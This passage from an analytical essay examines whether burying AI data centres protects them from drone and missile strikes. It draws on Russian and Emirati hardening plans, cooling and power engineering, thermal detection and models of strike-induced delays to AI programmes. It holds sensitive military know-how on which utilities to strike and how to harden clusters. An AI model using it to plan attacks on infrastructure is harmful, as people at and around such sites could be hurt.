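The raids also bear on RAND's doubts about capability. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit several data centres inside a nuclear-armed state within weeks, though that is far fewer than hundreds. The two countries had already been at war for years, and one Russian university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the leaders in AI, so the raids did not deprive Moscow of a chance at dominance. They therefore offer little guidance to a Chinese or American leader deciding whether to start a war over a rival's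 computers.

### Plans to go underground

Russia responded within weeks. On 25 October the newspaper Kommersant reported that the Ministry of Digital Development had approved recommendations for protecting data centres from drones. They divide critical sites into three classes. The top class consists of strategic facilities whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, and the ministry recommends putting any of these still under construction underground or in bunkers. It recommends making existing sites less visible from the air and surrounding them with layers of defences. The Insider reported that operators had already started hanging anti-drone nets and that the new measures could raise data centre prices by up to 10 percent.

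The ministry also wants protective structures to keep cooling and power supplies working, as well as the server halls. The Gulf strikes showed why these utilities need protection, and American planners had been drawing the same lesson from the attacker's side since the 1990s. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) presents camouflage as the main proposal and burial as a possibility. The state-owned telecoms firm Rostelecom has discussed moving some data centres underground with the mining company Norilsk Nickel, according to a Russian newspaper report relayed in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026).

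The UAE is considering burying parts of the largest project, a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi announced in 2025, built with American companies and covering 26 square kilometres. Officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran's attacks, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened the campus by name in a video. In September, Reuters reported that the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Some would be underground, and officials were considering putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

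Besides burial, the sources described air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned but the details were under continuous review. Warner (2026) notes in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai's new airport may also get some underground facilities, so the country's planners are not treating data centres as a special case.

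These plans weaken the claim that hardening reveals hostile intent. The UAE has an obvious reason to protect its computers from Iranian drones, as does any other country within range of enemy drones. If many countries bury data centres for this kind of defence, rivals will find it harder to tell which governments are preparing a bid for dominance. Depth might still be a clue to intent, because stopping a small drone takes far less than 100 metres of granite.

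### A few megawatts and a few thousand

Underground data centres already exist in the United States, China and Europe, in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Their owners mostly chose these sites for security, steady temperatures or cheap ready-made space, and many are tiny compared with an AI cluster. The table uses electrical power, the usual measure of a data centre's size, to compare two well-known underground sites in Europe with the stages of the Emirati project.

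| Site | Setting | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | Former civil defence shelter in granite | 1.5 megawatts of backup generators |
| Lefdal Mine, Norway | Disused mine beside a fjord | 200 megawatts, advertised as its eventual capacity |
| Stargate UAE, first instalment | First part of the Abu Dhabi campus, due in 2026 | 200 megawatts |
| Stargate UAE, complete | First phase of the campus | 1,000 megawatts |
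| Whole Emirati project | Now likely to be spread across the country | 5,000 megawatts |

Pionen's generators could supply less than 1 percent of the power for the first instalment in Abu Dhabi. Lefdal is a better guide to what is possible, because at full capacity it would match that instalment. The first phase would need five mines like Lefdal, and the whole project would need twenty-five. Builders can put hundreds of megawatts underground where a huge cavity already exists next to cold water, but the UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains only in the north and north-east.

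The reported Emirati plan fits these limits. Computers that hold military data may need only a few megawatts, which an ordinary bunker can support. The first phase of the campus is going ahead in Abu Dhabi with some added protection from air attack, and the rest will probably rely on being spread across many sites.

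## What a buried AI cluster would have to keep open

An AI cluster inside a mountain would depend on connections to the surface far more than a command post or a centrifuge plant does, because it would use as much electricity as a large city and turn nearly all of it into heat. No government or company has published an engineering design for a buried cluster of that size, so the figures below are estimates from general engineering for two hypothetical clusters, one that gives off 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of heat and one that gives off 10 megawatts.

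A gigawatt is about the size of the largest sites now running, and more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. In September 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. By November a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The site figures leave out cooling and other support equipment, which adds roughly 20 to 40 percent at peak load. A site with a gigawatt of computers would therefore have up to 1.4 gigawatts of heat to remove, so the calculations below err on the low side.

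### Where the electricity goes

A computer turns almost all its electricity into heat, because the data it produces, unlike a factory's products, carries away almost no energy. The Department of the Army's engineering manual *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) treats all the electricity used in a sealed facility as waste heat, except for the little that leaves in communication signals. In a closed hall holding a million cubic metres of air, a gigawatt would warm the air by nearly 1 °C every second. The machines and walls would absorb some of the heat, but the operators would have only minutes to respond.

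A small computing load can help heat a buried facility. Cheyenne Mountain, the American missile-warning centre in Colorado, had no furnaces in the 1990s. Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) describes how its computers helped to warm about 1,500 staff in a cave whose rock stays at 10 to 13 °C. With more computers, the rock soon cannot absorb all the heat. HPAC Engineering's *Colossal Cave Network Needed Evaporative Cooling* describes an American underground complex where computers and data storage produced so much heat that the operators had to add cooling equipment on the surface.

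### Removing a gigawatt with air or water

The simplest way to remove heat is to blow outside air through the halls. The flow needed is

airflow = P/(ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), c is the energy that warms a kilogram of air by one degree (1,005 joules) and ΔT is the number of degrees by which the air warms on its way through. For a gigawatt and a 15 °C rise, this gives about 55,000 cubic metres a second. If the air moves at 15 metres a second, a stiff wind, the ventilation shafts need a total cross-section of about 3,700 square metres. That is 47 round shafts, each 10 metres across, to bring the air in, and at least as many to take it out.

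A designer can reduce the airflow or the width of the shafts. Letting the air warm by 30 °C halves the flow, which is possible in a cool climate with chips that tolerate warm coolant. Moving the air faster allows narrower shafts but requires much stronger fans. The Army engineers found that fans quickly become the largest extra load once resistance to the airflow exceeds about 5 inches of water, or 1,245 pascals. At that resistance, moving 55,000 cubic metres a second would take about 69 megawatts even with perfectly efficient fans. Blast valves and dust filters, which a military site would want in its shafts, add to the resistance.

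Evaporating water removes much more heat per kilogram, about 2.4 million joules. Removing a gigawatt of heat this way takes 417 kilograms of water a second, or about 36,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill fourteen Olympic swimming pools. The Army manual's rule of 55 cubic feet of water for each megawatt-hour of heat gives about 37,000 tonnes. A real cooling tower would need more, because operators have to drain some water regularly to stop salts from building up.

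Evaporative cooling still needs air to carry the vapour out. According to the manual, it needs about half the airflow of direct air cooling, so underground towers would still require roughly 1,800 square metres of shaft in each direction. Towers on the surface would need only pipes, not shafts, but an attacker could hit them without having to penetrate the rock.

Pipes can be small because a cubic metre of water holds nearly 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic metre of air for the same rise in temperature. Removing a gigawatt of heat with a 10 °C rise takes 24 cubic metres of water per second, which would fit through a tunnel a little over 3 metres wide. Another tunnel would bring the water back from the cooling towers. If a large river or the sea is nearby, the operators could discharge the warm water there instead of using towers.

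The Soviet Union cooled a heat source of similar size underground. It built three plutonium-producing reactors at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, 250 to 300 metres below the surface, according to Bellona (2001), an environmental group. Each probably gave off more than a gigawatt of heat. *Migration of radioactive contaminants discharged into the Yenisei river* (2010) reports that cooling water from the reactors had gone into the Yenisei since 1958, and that scientists measured contamination as far as 890 kilometres downstream. An AI cluster's water would be warm but not radioactive. The reactors show that engineers can remove a gigawatt of heat from under deep rock for decades if they have a large river beside the mountain and can keep the water flowing.

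This weakens the claim by Hendrycks and his colleagues that cooling makes burial impractical, though cooling does rule out most sites. A desert mountain, for example, might have excellent granite but nowhere to discharge the heat.

### Closing the doors

Military engineers have worked for decades on the harder problem of keeping a facility running with every opening closed. The 1983 manual sorts facilities by the blast pressure they must withstand. Those built for tens of pounds per square inch can keep using outside air for cooling. Those built for hundreds should take in air only for people and engines. "Superhard" facilities, built for thousands and usually deep underground, must keep all their heat inside during and after an attack. In peacetime, even these send their heat to ordinary cooling towers on the surface, which planners expect to lose in an attack.

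Inside, the heat goes into a heat sink, usually a chamber full of cold water. The time it lasts is

time = V × 4.19 million × ΔT/P

where V is the volume of water in cubic metres and 4.19 million is the number of joules that warm a cubic metre by one degree. A million cubic metres warmed by 30 °C would absorb a gigawatt for 35 hours. The manual's more cautious rule gives 33. It also assumes that mixing and stray heat waste a tenth of the capacity, which would bring the 35 hours down to 31.

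Miners took 367 days to excavate Cheyenne Mountain and brought out about 350,000 cubic metres of rubble, according to Chavana's *Airmen operate America's fortress*. Running a gigawatt cluster sealed for thirty days would take more than 20 million cubic metres of water, nearly sixty times the volume of rubble removed from Cheyenne Mountain.

Ice would help, because melting it absorbs a lot of heat before the water begins to warm. A million cubic metres of solid ice, melted and then warmed to 45 °C, would last about five and a half days. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a reissue of a 1986 manual that the military has since cancelled, discusses the machinery for this in detail, including the screw conveyor that spreads the ice along the reservoir. The owner would have to freeze the water beforehand and keep it frozen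 for years in case of an attack.

Boiling the water and letting the steam escape is even more effective, and can shrink the reservoir by a factor of 10 to 25, by the 1983 manual's estimate. This suits hot engines but not computer chips, which need coolant well below 100 °C. It also requires an opening to vent the steam.

### What the rock can absorb

The mountain itself is the obvious place to put the heat, and it has an enormous capacity. The trouble is that heat moves through rock very slowly. Once the layer next to the wall has warmed up, it insulates the cold rock behind it. For a flat wall held ΔT degrees warmer than the rock, the heat flowing into each square metre after a time t is

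q = k × ΔT/√(π × α × t)

where k is the rock's conductivity and α measures how fast a change in temperature spreads through it. With typical values for granite (k = 3 watts per metre per degree, α = 1.2 millionths of a square metre per second), a wall 30 °C warmer than the rock takes in about 770 watts per square metre after an hour but only 29 after a month. To absorb a gigawatt at that point, the cluster would need about 35 square kilometres of wall. In tunnels 10 metres wide and 10 metres high, counting floor and ceiling, that comes to 870 kilometres of tunnel.

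The formula underestimates how much heat the rock around a tunnel absorbs, because heat spreads outwards from a tunnel in all directions. Correcting for this might raise the uptake after a month by a third, but the cluster would still need more than 600 kilometres of tunnel. After a year, the rock would absorb heat at less than a third of the rate it did after a month.

Experiments agree with the formula's prediction that the rate of heat loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time. *An Earth Heat Sink Concept for Underground Power Sources* (Garg, 1973), a study for the US Navy, cites figures for a warm plate buried in soil. The plate loses 20 units of heat per hour after one hour, 5 after sixteen hours and a third of a unit after 3,600 hours.

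A full-scale test in March 1956 measured how much the surrounding rock adds to a water reservoir's capacity to absorb heat. *Heat Absorbing Capacity of an Underground Reservoir used as a Heat Sink*, Peavy and Dill's report for the Army, describes pumping about 1.8 megawatts of heat from an underground installation into 1.5 million gallons (5,700 cubic metres) of water. After 117 hours, the water leaving the reservoir was too warm to keep using in the same way. The rock had absorbed only 11 percent of the heat, which extended the reservoir's use by 13 hours. A gigawatt cluster would produce as much heat as the entire test in about 13 minutes.

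Heating the rock can also damage it. Garg cites an earlier trial of a rock heat sink in which thermal stress and moisture getting into the rock caused severe structural failures. *Field Test of a Steam Condenser Heat Sink Concept* (Quinn, Aamot and Greenberg, 1974) reports another trial, in which falling rock disrupted measurements after the first few days. Both trials used purpose-built heat sinks. A builder who relied on the walls of the core hall to absorb heat would risk damaging the roof over the computers.

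### The same sums for 10 megawatts

All the requirements calculated here are proportional to the heat, so a cluster one-hundredth the size needs one-hundredth of the air, water or wall. They become practical at about the scale for which the Army wrote its manuals. In one worked example in the 2003 reissue, a facility with a heat load of 0.59 megawatts stays sealed for ten days. Garg had in mind facilities of 100 to 500 kilowatts, sealed for perhaps two weeks. The 1983 manual covers power supplies up to about 3 megawatts. Cheyenne Mountain is larger, with six generators of just over 1.7 megawatts each, or about 10 megawatts in all. Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* gives the volume of its heat-sink reservoir as 17,000 cubic metres, which the table uses as an example of what a government has built.

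| Requirement | 1 gigawatt | 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air, warmed by 15 °C | 55,000 cubic metres a second | 550 cubic metres a second |
| Shafts in each direction, at 15 metres a second | 3,700 square metres (47 shafts, each 10 metres across) | 37 square metres (one shaft, 7 metres across) |
| Water, if evaporation does the cooling | 36,000 tonnes a day | 360 tonnes a day |
| How long 17,000 cubic metres of stored water lasts, warmed by 30 °C | 36 minutes | 59 hours |
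| How long a million cubic metres lasts | 35 hours | 145 days |
| Granite wall needed after a month, 30 °C warmer than the rock | 35 square kilometres | 0.35 square kilometres |
| Diesel fuel, if generators supply the power | 5,000 tonnes a day | 50 tonnes a day |

A 10-megawatt hall could therefore run with its doors shut for days on a reservoir no larger than existing ones, and for a month on about 200,000 cubic metres of water. That would be expensive, but a determined government could do it. Fuel, spare parts and food for the staff might then run out before the cold water.

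The drawback is that 10 megawatts would run only roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, or fewer but faster new ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the leading data centres already had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in mid-2024, and Epoch AI has since found that the record doubles every seven months. A 10-megawatt hall could run a finished AI model for an army or a cabinet office, but it could not train a model to compete with those from the largest sites.

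No sharp line separates the two sizes. A 100-megawatt cluster would need about 370 square metres of air shaft for intake and the same for exhaust, and running it sealed for a month would take 2 million cubic metres of water. An owner might accept shafts that large but give up on sealed operation, which becomes unrealistic at a much smaller cluster size than burial does.

### Power and fuel

Bringing in a gigawatt of electricity is easier than removing a gigawatt of heat. One or two high-voltage lines can carry the power, and cables can run through a tunnel. The large transformers usually found at the end of the line are harder to protect, and they are slow to replace because manufacturers build them to order. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that owners of the largest proposed campuses, of several gigawatts each, plan to build their own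 off-grid supply, while others plan to combine the grid with smaller plants on site. An off-grid site that burns gas depends on a pipeline instead of a power line.

Putting the generators underground makes the heat problem worse. An engine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off the other 60 percent as heat. Engines producing a gigawatt of electricity would give off 1.5 gigawatts of heat, on top of the gigawatt from the computers. Some of the engine heat leaves with the exhaust, but cooling systems have to remove the rest. The engines would burn about 5,000 tonnes of diesel a day, so a month's reserve would be 150,000 tonnes.

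Gas turbines producing a gigawatt would also take in 4,200 to 6,100 cubic metres of air a second, by the Corps of Engineers' figures, which would require four or five more of the 10-metre shafts. Army engineers studied diesels that recycle their own exhaust and draw oxygen from tanks. At the rate of an experimental unit described in the 1983 manual, generating a gigawatt this way would consume about 35,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. A better engine might halve that, but the amount would still be impractical.

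A nuclear reactor needs no air and can run for a year or more without new fuel. But a typical one turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a buried cluster that used one would have to get rid of 3 gigawatts of heat instead of 1. That would triple its demand for cooling water, so a reactor would suit hardly any site except a mountain beside a big river.

Batteries can cover short gaps in power. About 200 shipping containers of modern lithium batteries would hold an hour's supply for the whole cluster, plenty of time to save the work and shut down in order, but they could not keep it running through an attack that lasted days. According to the 1983 manual, with any stored supply, the commander has to decide whether an unexplained loss of outside power is an attack, because switching to the reserves starts to use them up.

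### Data links

Communications are the easiest connection to duplicate. A fibre-optic cable as thick as a thumb can carry an enormous amount of data through a small opening, and an owner can lay several by different routes. Aandal's *Modernizing Infrastructure in Cheyenne Mountain* describes this being done at Cheyenne Mountain.

How much the links matter depends on the cluster's job. A cluster that answers questions for outside users is useless once they can't reach it, but one that is training a new model can work for weeks with little contact if its data is already inside. The trained model can then be carried out by hand, since a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single storage drive. Cutting the fibre would therefore do little to disrupt a training run in one mountain, but would do much more to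 one spread over several sites, because the computers have to keep exchanging updates.

### Heat gives the site away

Burying a cluster would hide its computers but leave its cooling equipment exposed, so the site would still be easy to notice. Epoch AI already estimates the power of surface data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and sometimes uses thermal images.

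Heat from a hall 100 metres down would take decades to reach the surface through granite, so it would not show through the mountain. US government researchers are studying how to find underground spaces from the air by their thermal signature. NNSS, the Nevada test site where the Pentagon once tried explosives on tunnels, describes one such project, which aims in part to learn how deep the method can reach. An observer would hardly need it to find a gigawatt cluster, because the heat has to come out at the shafts, the towers or the riverbank.

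Hiding the waste heat takes either a lot of space or a lot of water. Bare ground in a light wind loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree Celsius it is warmer than its surroundings. The owner would have to spread a gigawatt over about 100 square kilometres to keep the ground only 1 °C warmer. The same gigawatt would warm a river carrying 500 cubic metres a second by about half a degree once the water had mixed, which is easy to miss from space. The plume near the outlet would be much warmer unless the operators diluted the discharge first.

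Sepp's methods for disguising small bunkers do not scale up well. Diluting the exhaust from a one-gigawatt cluster to within 1 °C of the outside air would take more than 800,000 cubic metres of air a second, and a convincing dummy vent would have to give off hundreds of megawatts of heat. A 10-megawatt cluster could use both methods, and would give off no more heat than an ordinary factory.

Heat would also reveal whether the cluster was working. At Fordow, analysts had to guess from lorries and roads whether the plant had stopped. A cluster cools when it loses power and warms up within hours of restarting, so an attacker with thermal images could follow the repair almost day by day. That would make battle damage assessment easier than it was for any site in Iran. This is an inference from the physics, since nobody has attacked such a cluster. The images would show how much power the computers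 were using, but not what they were computing or whether the owner had moved the important work elsewhere.

### When the power or cooling fails

If outside power fails, batteries take over at once and generators start within a minute or so. This usually works. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to drop off the grid together and switch to their backup supplies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, investigated because the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand endangered the grid by leaving it with too much power.

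If the backup fails too, the machines stop. If they lose only cooling, they can run slightly longer. Suppose a chip gives off 1,000 watts, and the chip and its metal cooling plate together need as much heat to warm by one degree as a kilogram of copper. Without coolant, the chip warms by about 2.6 °C a second and could be 50 °C hotter in under 20 seconds. Sensors slow the chip down and then switch it off before it burns out. Because this happens so quickly, data centres commonly put the coolant pumps on battery power as well.

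A sudden stop does little lasting harm to most equipment. In August 2015 lightning struck the local grid four times near a Google data centre in Belgium, and some storage systems lost power. Google reported permanent data loss on less than 0.000001 percent of the disk space in the affected zone. On 19 July 2022, the hottest day on record in Britain, several cooling systems failed together at a Google site in London. Staff switched off part of the site to protect the machines, and services came back over the next day or so.

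Heat can do more damage if staff respond slowly. In August 2023, a brief dip in the grid's voltage knocked out the chillers at a Microsoft data centre near Sydney. As the temperature rose, staff shut down some machines to protect them. Most of the equipment survived, but according to Microsoft's review, several components needed replacing before all the storage would work again.

AI chips run hotter and sit closer together than the chips in these ordinary cloud data centres. The best evidence for AI training comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days, a run on about 16,000 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful work.

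An AI cluster could resume training after a power cut because training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything needed to continue from that point. After a failure, the operators replace the broken parts and restart from the latest checkpoint. If the software saves one every half hour, a power cut destroys 15 minutes of work on average. The owner also loses the time until power returns, plus the hours or days it takes to test and restart hundreds of thousands of chips. Some chips will not restart, as happens after any large shutdown, so the owner will need spares.

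Cutting the power would delay an AI cluster much less than it delayed the centrifuges at Natanz, where the 2021 blackout may have set back Iran's enrichment by nine months. A cluster that lost power for a day would probably lose a few days of work. To stop it for nine months, an attacker would have to keep the power or cooling off for most of that time, or destroy equipment that takes as long to replace.

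A long power outage could do more damage underground than on the surface, because of water. Tunnels leak, and many rely on electric pumps to stay dry. The 1983 manual calls for drainage by gravity into a reservoir, since the pumps may have no power after an attack, and warns that the shock of an explosion can open new paths for groundwater. Moisture can also condense on the machines once they are cold and the dehumidifiers are off. Chips that survive the first minute without power may not survive three months in a wet tunnel unless someone inside can keep a few pumps and dehumidifiers running. That takes kilowatts rather than megawatts, so a small generator with its own fuel and air supply may do more to protect the chips than anything else in the facility.

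## How far functional defeat lowers the value of burying AI compute

An attacker who shuts down the cooling of a buried AI cluster leaves most of its chips intact, and the owner can use them again once cooling is restored. The value of burial therefore depends on how long the chips stay idle and how often the attacker can repeat the shutdown. No published work measures either for a buried cluster, so any answer is an inference from missile tunnels, centrifuge halls and general engineering.

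### Three views of burial

One argument that burial has little value is that a gigawatt cluster has to release its heat at the surface, where the rock can't protect its cooling equipment. Even with a million cubic metres of stored cold water, the cluster could run sealed for only about a day and a half. An attacker can therefore shut it down by destroying the surface cooling, without reaching the computers underground. Extra shafts make the cluster harder to cut off, but each is another possible way in for explosives, as at Fordow.

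Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. It lists underground construction among the costly measures that may not reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of outside power. If that is right, a buried cluster that loses power or cooling would stop as quickly as one in a warehouse, despite the years spent tunnelling.

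The argument that burial remains valuable rests on the months after the strike. Bombing a warehouse above ground destroys the chips, which only a handful of factories in the world can make. Striking the utilities of a buried site destroys pumps, pipes and fans, which ordinary industrial suppliers can replace. The chips and saved checkpoints survive, so the owner loses time but no technology. To keep the project stopped, the attacker has to strike again after every repair, against defenders who now expect it. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, lists hardened underground data centres among the ways the United States might keep racing under attack.

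Both arguments can be true, but in different wars. Iran's missile bases worked poorly while aircraft could return every few days, and recovered once the bombing stopped. This suggests that once the chips are too deep for weapons to reach, more depth doesn't help, and the outcome depends on whether the attacker can strike again faster than the owner can make repairs.

### A cluster needs all its cooling

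In the model of closing and reopening tunnels, an entrance is open for a fraction r/(r + c) of the time, where r is the repair rate and c is the rate at which the attacker closes an open entrance. A missile base with five exits can still launch after losing four.

A cluster can't do this, because its chips give off heat in proportion to the work they do. Suppose it has five cooling paths, each carrying a fifth of the heat. When one fails, the operators have to switch off about a fifth of the chips or slow them all down. Over a long campaign, the cluster's average output is

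output = r/(r + c)

however many paths the builders divide the cooling into. Dividing it helps only if the attacker then has to spread the same number of weapons over more targets, and if the owner has enough crews to repair them all.

Spare capacity helps more. The last column of the table assumes a cluster with eight cooling paths, any five of which can carry the full load, so the owner has paid for 60 percent more cooling than the cluster needs. All the rates are illustrative, and the table assumes that each path fails and recovers independently.

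| Average repair time | Average time before the next successful strike on a repaired path | Missile base with five exits: share of time usable | Cluster with five paths, all needed: average output | Cluster with eight paths, five needed: average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 days | 99.6% | 67% | 93% |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 97% | 50% | 76% |
| 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 76% | 25% | 40% |
| 6 weeks | 4 days | 37% | 9% | 14% |

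The spare paths help when the attacker is slow to return. They barely matter against an attacker who returns within days of a six-week repair. A missile base under the same attack could still launch more than a third of the time. This supports the view that burial adds little, but only against an attacker who is free to return that soon.

The cluster is better off than the table shows, for two reasons. Its owner can give the remaining cooling to the most important job and let everything else wait, so losing half the output may reduce the value of its work by much less than half. Small clusters can also store enough cold water to outlast a repair. By the earlier arithmetic, a 10-megawatt hall would need about 290,000 cubic metres of water, warmed by 30 °C, to run for six weeks without outside cooling. If the attacker had also cut the power, it would need about 2,100 tonnes of diesel too. A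 government could build a reservoir that large, and an attacker would then have to keep the surface equipment out of action for six weeks before any chip stopped. Functional defeat therefore only slightly lowers the value of burying a hall that size.

### Thirteen strikes instead of one

As a rough comparison, suppose that replacing a gigawatt cluster's destroyed chips takes 18 months (78 weeks) and restoring its wrecked cooling takes six weeks. An attacker who can reach only the cooling would need 13 successful strikes, each landing just as the last repair finishes, to cause the same delay as one strike on unprotected chips.

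After n such strikes, the time that burial has saved the owner is

weeks saved = 78 − 6n

Functional defeat takes away about 8 percent of the value of burial if the attacker manages one strike, almost half with six strikes, and all of it with thirteen. An attacker who can still strike after 78 weeks could also destroy a rebuilt cluster on the surface, so burial regains some of its value in a very long war.

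Both starting numbers are uncertain. Six weeks is close to the 38 days Iran took on average to reopen a tunnel entrance after the ceasefire, but the time needed to dig out rubble is weak evidence of the time needed to rebuild a cooling plant. An owner with spare pumps might need two weeks, while one waiting for a factory to build large transformers might need half a year or more. Replacing the chips could take less than 18 months for a government that can commandeer them from its own companies, and far longer for one under sanctions. The table shows how many strikes on cooling or power it takes to match one strike on the chips, rounded up.

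| Time to replace destroyed chips | Outage of 2 weeks per strike | Outage of 6 weeks per strike | Outage of 26 weeks per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| 18 months | 39 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 years | 78 | 26 | 6 |

The value of burial varies enough across cases to support either of the opposing views. Burial forces the attacker into dozens of raids if chips are scarce and the owner has plenty of spares, but it saves almost nothing if chips are plentiful and the owner has no spare transformers. An owner may get closer to the first case by storing spares than by digging deeper. Hardening only the spares, or only copies of the trained model's weights, is a cheaper alternative to burying the whole cluster.

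Repairs may also get longer or shorter during a campaign. If each takes a quarter longer than the last because supplies are running out, seven strikes are enough to bring the total outage to 78 weeks. If crews instead get 10 percent faster with each repair, the total stays below 60 weeks no matter how many times the attacker strikes. Both effects probably occurred at Iran's missile bases, since bombs destroyed digging machines while the crews gained practice.

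An attacker might also stop early. If there is a 10 percent chance after each strike that a ceasefire, a shortage of weapons or a change of government ends the campaign, the attacker completes all thirteen strikes only about 28 percent of the time, and the average total outage is about 45 weeks. Real campaigns have been shorter still. The bombing of Iran that began in February 2026 lasted forty days, which is less than one six-week repair. An attacker who wrecked a cluster's cooling on the first day of that war and hit the repair work on the last would have kept the cluster idle for about twelve weeks.

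However, the surviving chips lose value while they sit idle. If the record for computing power at a single site kept doubling every seven months, the largest rival site would become about six times as powerful during a 78-week outage, but only about 15 percent more powerful during a six-week one. After the longer outage, the owner could switch the old chips back on without buying replacements, but would have fallen behind. Even if every chip survives, burial therefore protects an AI lead well against a few strikes but poorly against a long siege.

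### When new chips keep arriving

The analysis so far concerns one site, but a quantitative model published in July 2026 estimates how far strikes on computing power would set back an entire country. The target in the model is the amount of "effective compute" needed to train an AI system that a rival fears. Effective compute combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the software, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations doubles it. The model uses published forecasts and data on known clusters to project how much computing power the United States and China will have, and includes the effect of that computing power in speeding up software research. It then simulates an attack that removes some of a country's computing power and calculates how much later that country reaches the target.

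Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's current AI computing power has very little effect on the date if the country keeps building. Each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's did, so they soon outweigh the loss.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a country's computing power doubles every year and that an attack destroys 90 percent of it without touching future deliveries. After t years the country has 2^t − 0.9 times its original computing power, instead of 2^t. It is back where it started after about eleven months. Two years after the attack it has 3.1 times the original amount instead of 4, which puts it only about four months behind schedule. (The July model is far more detailed, but the effect is the same.)

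In the model, the greatest delay from attacking the chip supply chain is nearly ten times the greatest delay from attacking the clusters. But attacking the chip factories works best early, before anyone has seen a powerful system that might justify it. By the time the danger is obvious, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking factories and clusters together stays effective for longer. The most damaging scenario destroys 90 percent of the clusters, then 90 percent of the new computing power every month.

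Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. A government can also respond by giving 90 percent of the surviving chips to its leading company and using them all for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on factories and clusters.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, especially how quickly AI would improve its own software. The model assumes that the victim government pays to keep building after private investors are scared off. If the government didn't, the delays would be longer. The model also counts whole sites as targets, although destroying one might take several strikes, and it does not simulate air defences or retaliation. It estimates that a delay of several years would require striking several dozen targets. That is fewer than the hundreds of AI-related targets that Mazarr expects,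 but it would still take far more than a single raid.

The July model doesn't include buried clusters and assumes that attacked chips are permanently lost. Disabling them temporarily would have a smaller effect. If an attack switched off every AI chip in a country for six weeks, research that needs computers would stop, then resume with all the old chips plus any delivered during the shutdown. The delay would be unlikely to exceed six weeks plus the time to restart. A one-off functional strike on a country's clusters would therefore do very little to slow its AI programme.

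For the country as a whole, though, burial also saves less time than the 78-week figure suggests. In the doubling example, burying every cluster would spare the country about four months of delay two years later, not eighteen. Burial matters more if the chip factories are also out of action, because destroyed chips can't be replaced and a buried stock of working ones may be the only large supply left. It is worth most to a country that can't buy or make replacements. Russia is in that position now, and almost any country could be after a war over Taiwan.

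Having to return is also a smaller handicap than it first appears, because in the July model even an attacker who can destroy chips must keep destroying new ones to gain several years. Against buried clusters, the same attacker would have to keep cooling and power out of action for the whole intended delay, and the owner would get all the old chips back when the campaign ended.

### What carries over from Iran

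The evidence for functional defeat comes mostly from Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and could not stop the attackers from controlling the air. An attack on an AI cluster in China or the United States would differ on both points.

Some of the lessons should still apply in China. Rock stops a conventional bomb in any country, cooling systems have to release heat outside the mountain, and a repair crew that can work undisturbed will eventually finish. The rate at which an attacker can return to strike again doesn't carry over. In the model, China's geology doesn't change r much, but its defences could make c very small.

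*China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024) describes an arsenal of missiles, air defence systems, advanced fighters and electronic weapons built to counter American military action near China. The Chinese military also has a redundant command and surveillance network, which would help it keep fighting after the first raid. Stealth bombers or long-range missiles might get through once, but repeating the strike every six weeks for a year and a half, possibly against a mountain deep in the interior, would require defeating those defences first. That would mean a very large war, in which a cluster's cooling system would be a minor objective.

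The attacker would also find it harder to see repairs in a war with China than in Iran, where analysts could count reopened tunnels from commercial images. In peacetime, the heat from a restarted cluster would make its progress easy to follow from space. But according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China has already deployed lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites, and is probably developing jammers against radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness. An attacker might therefore have to strike again without knowing whether the last strike had worked.

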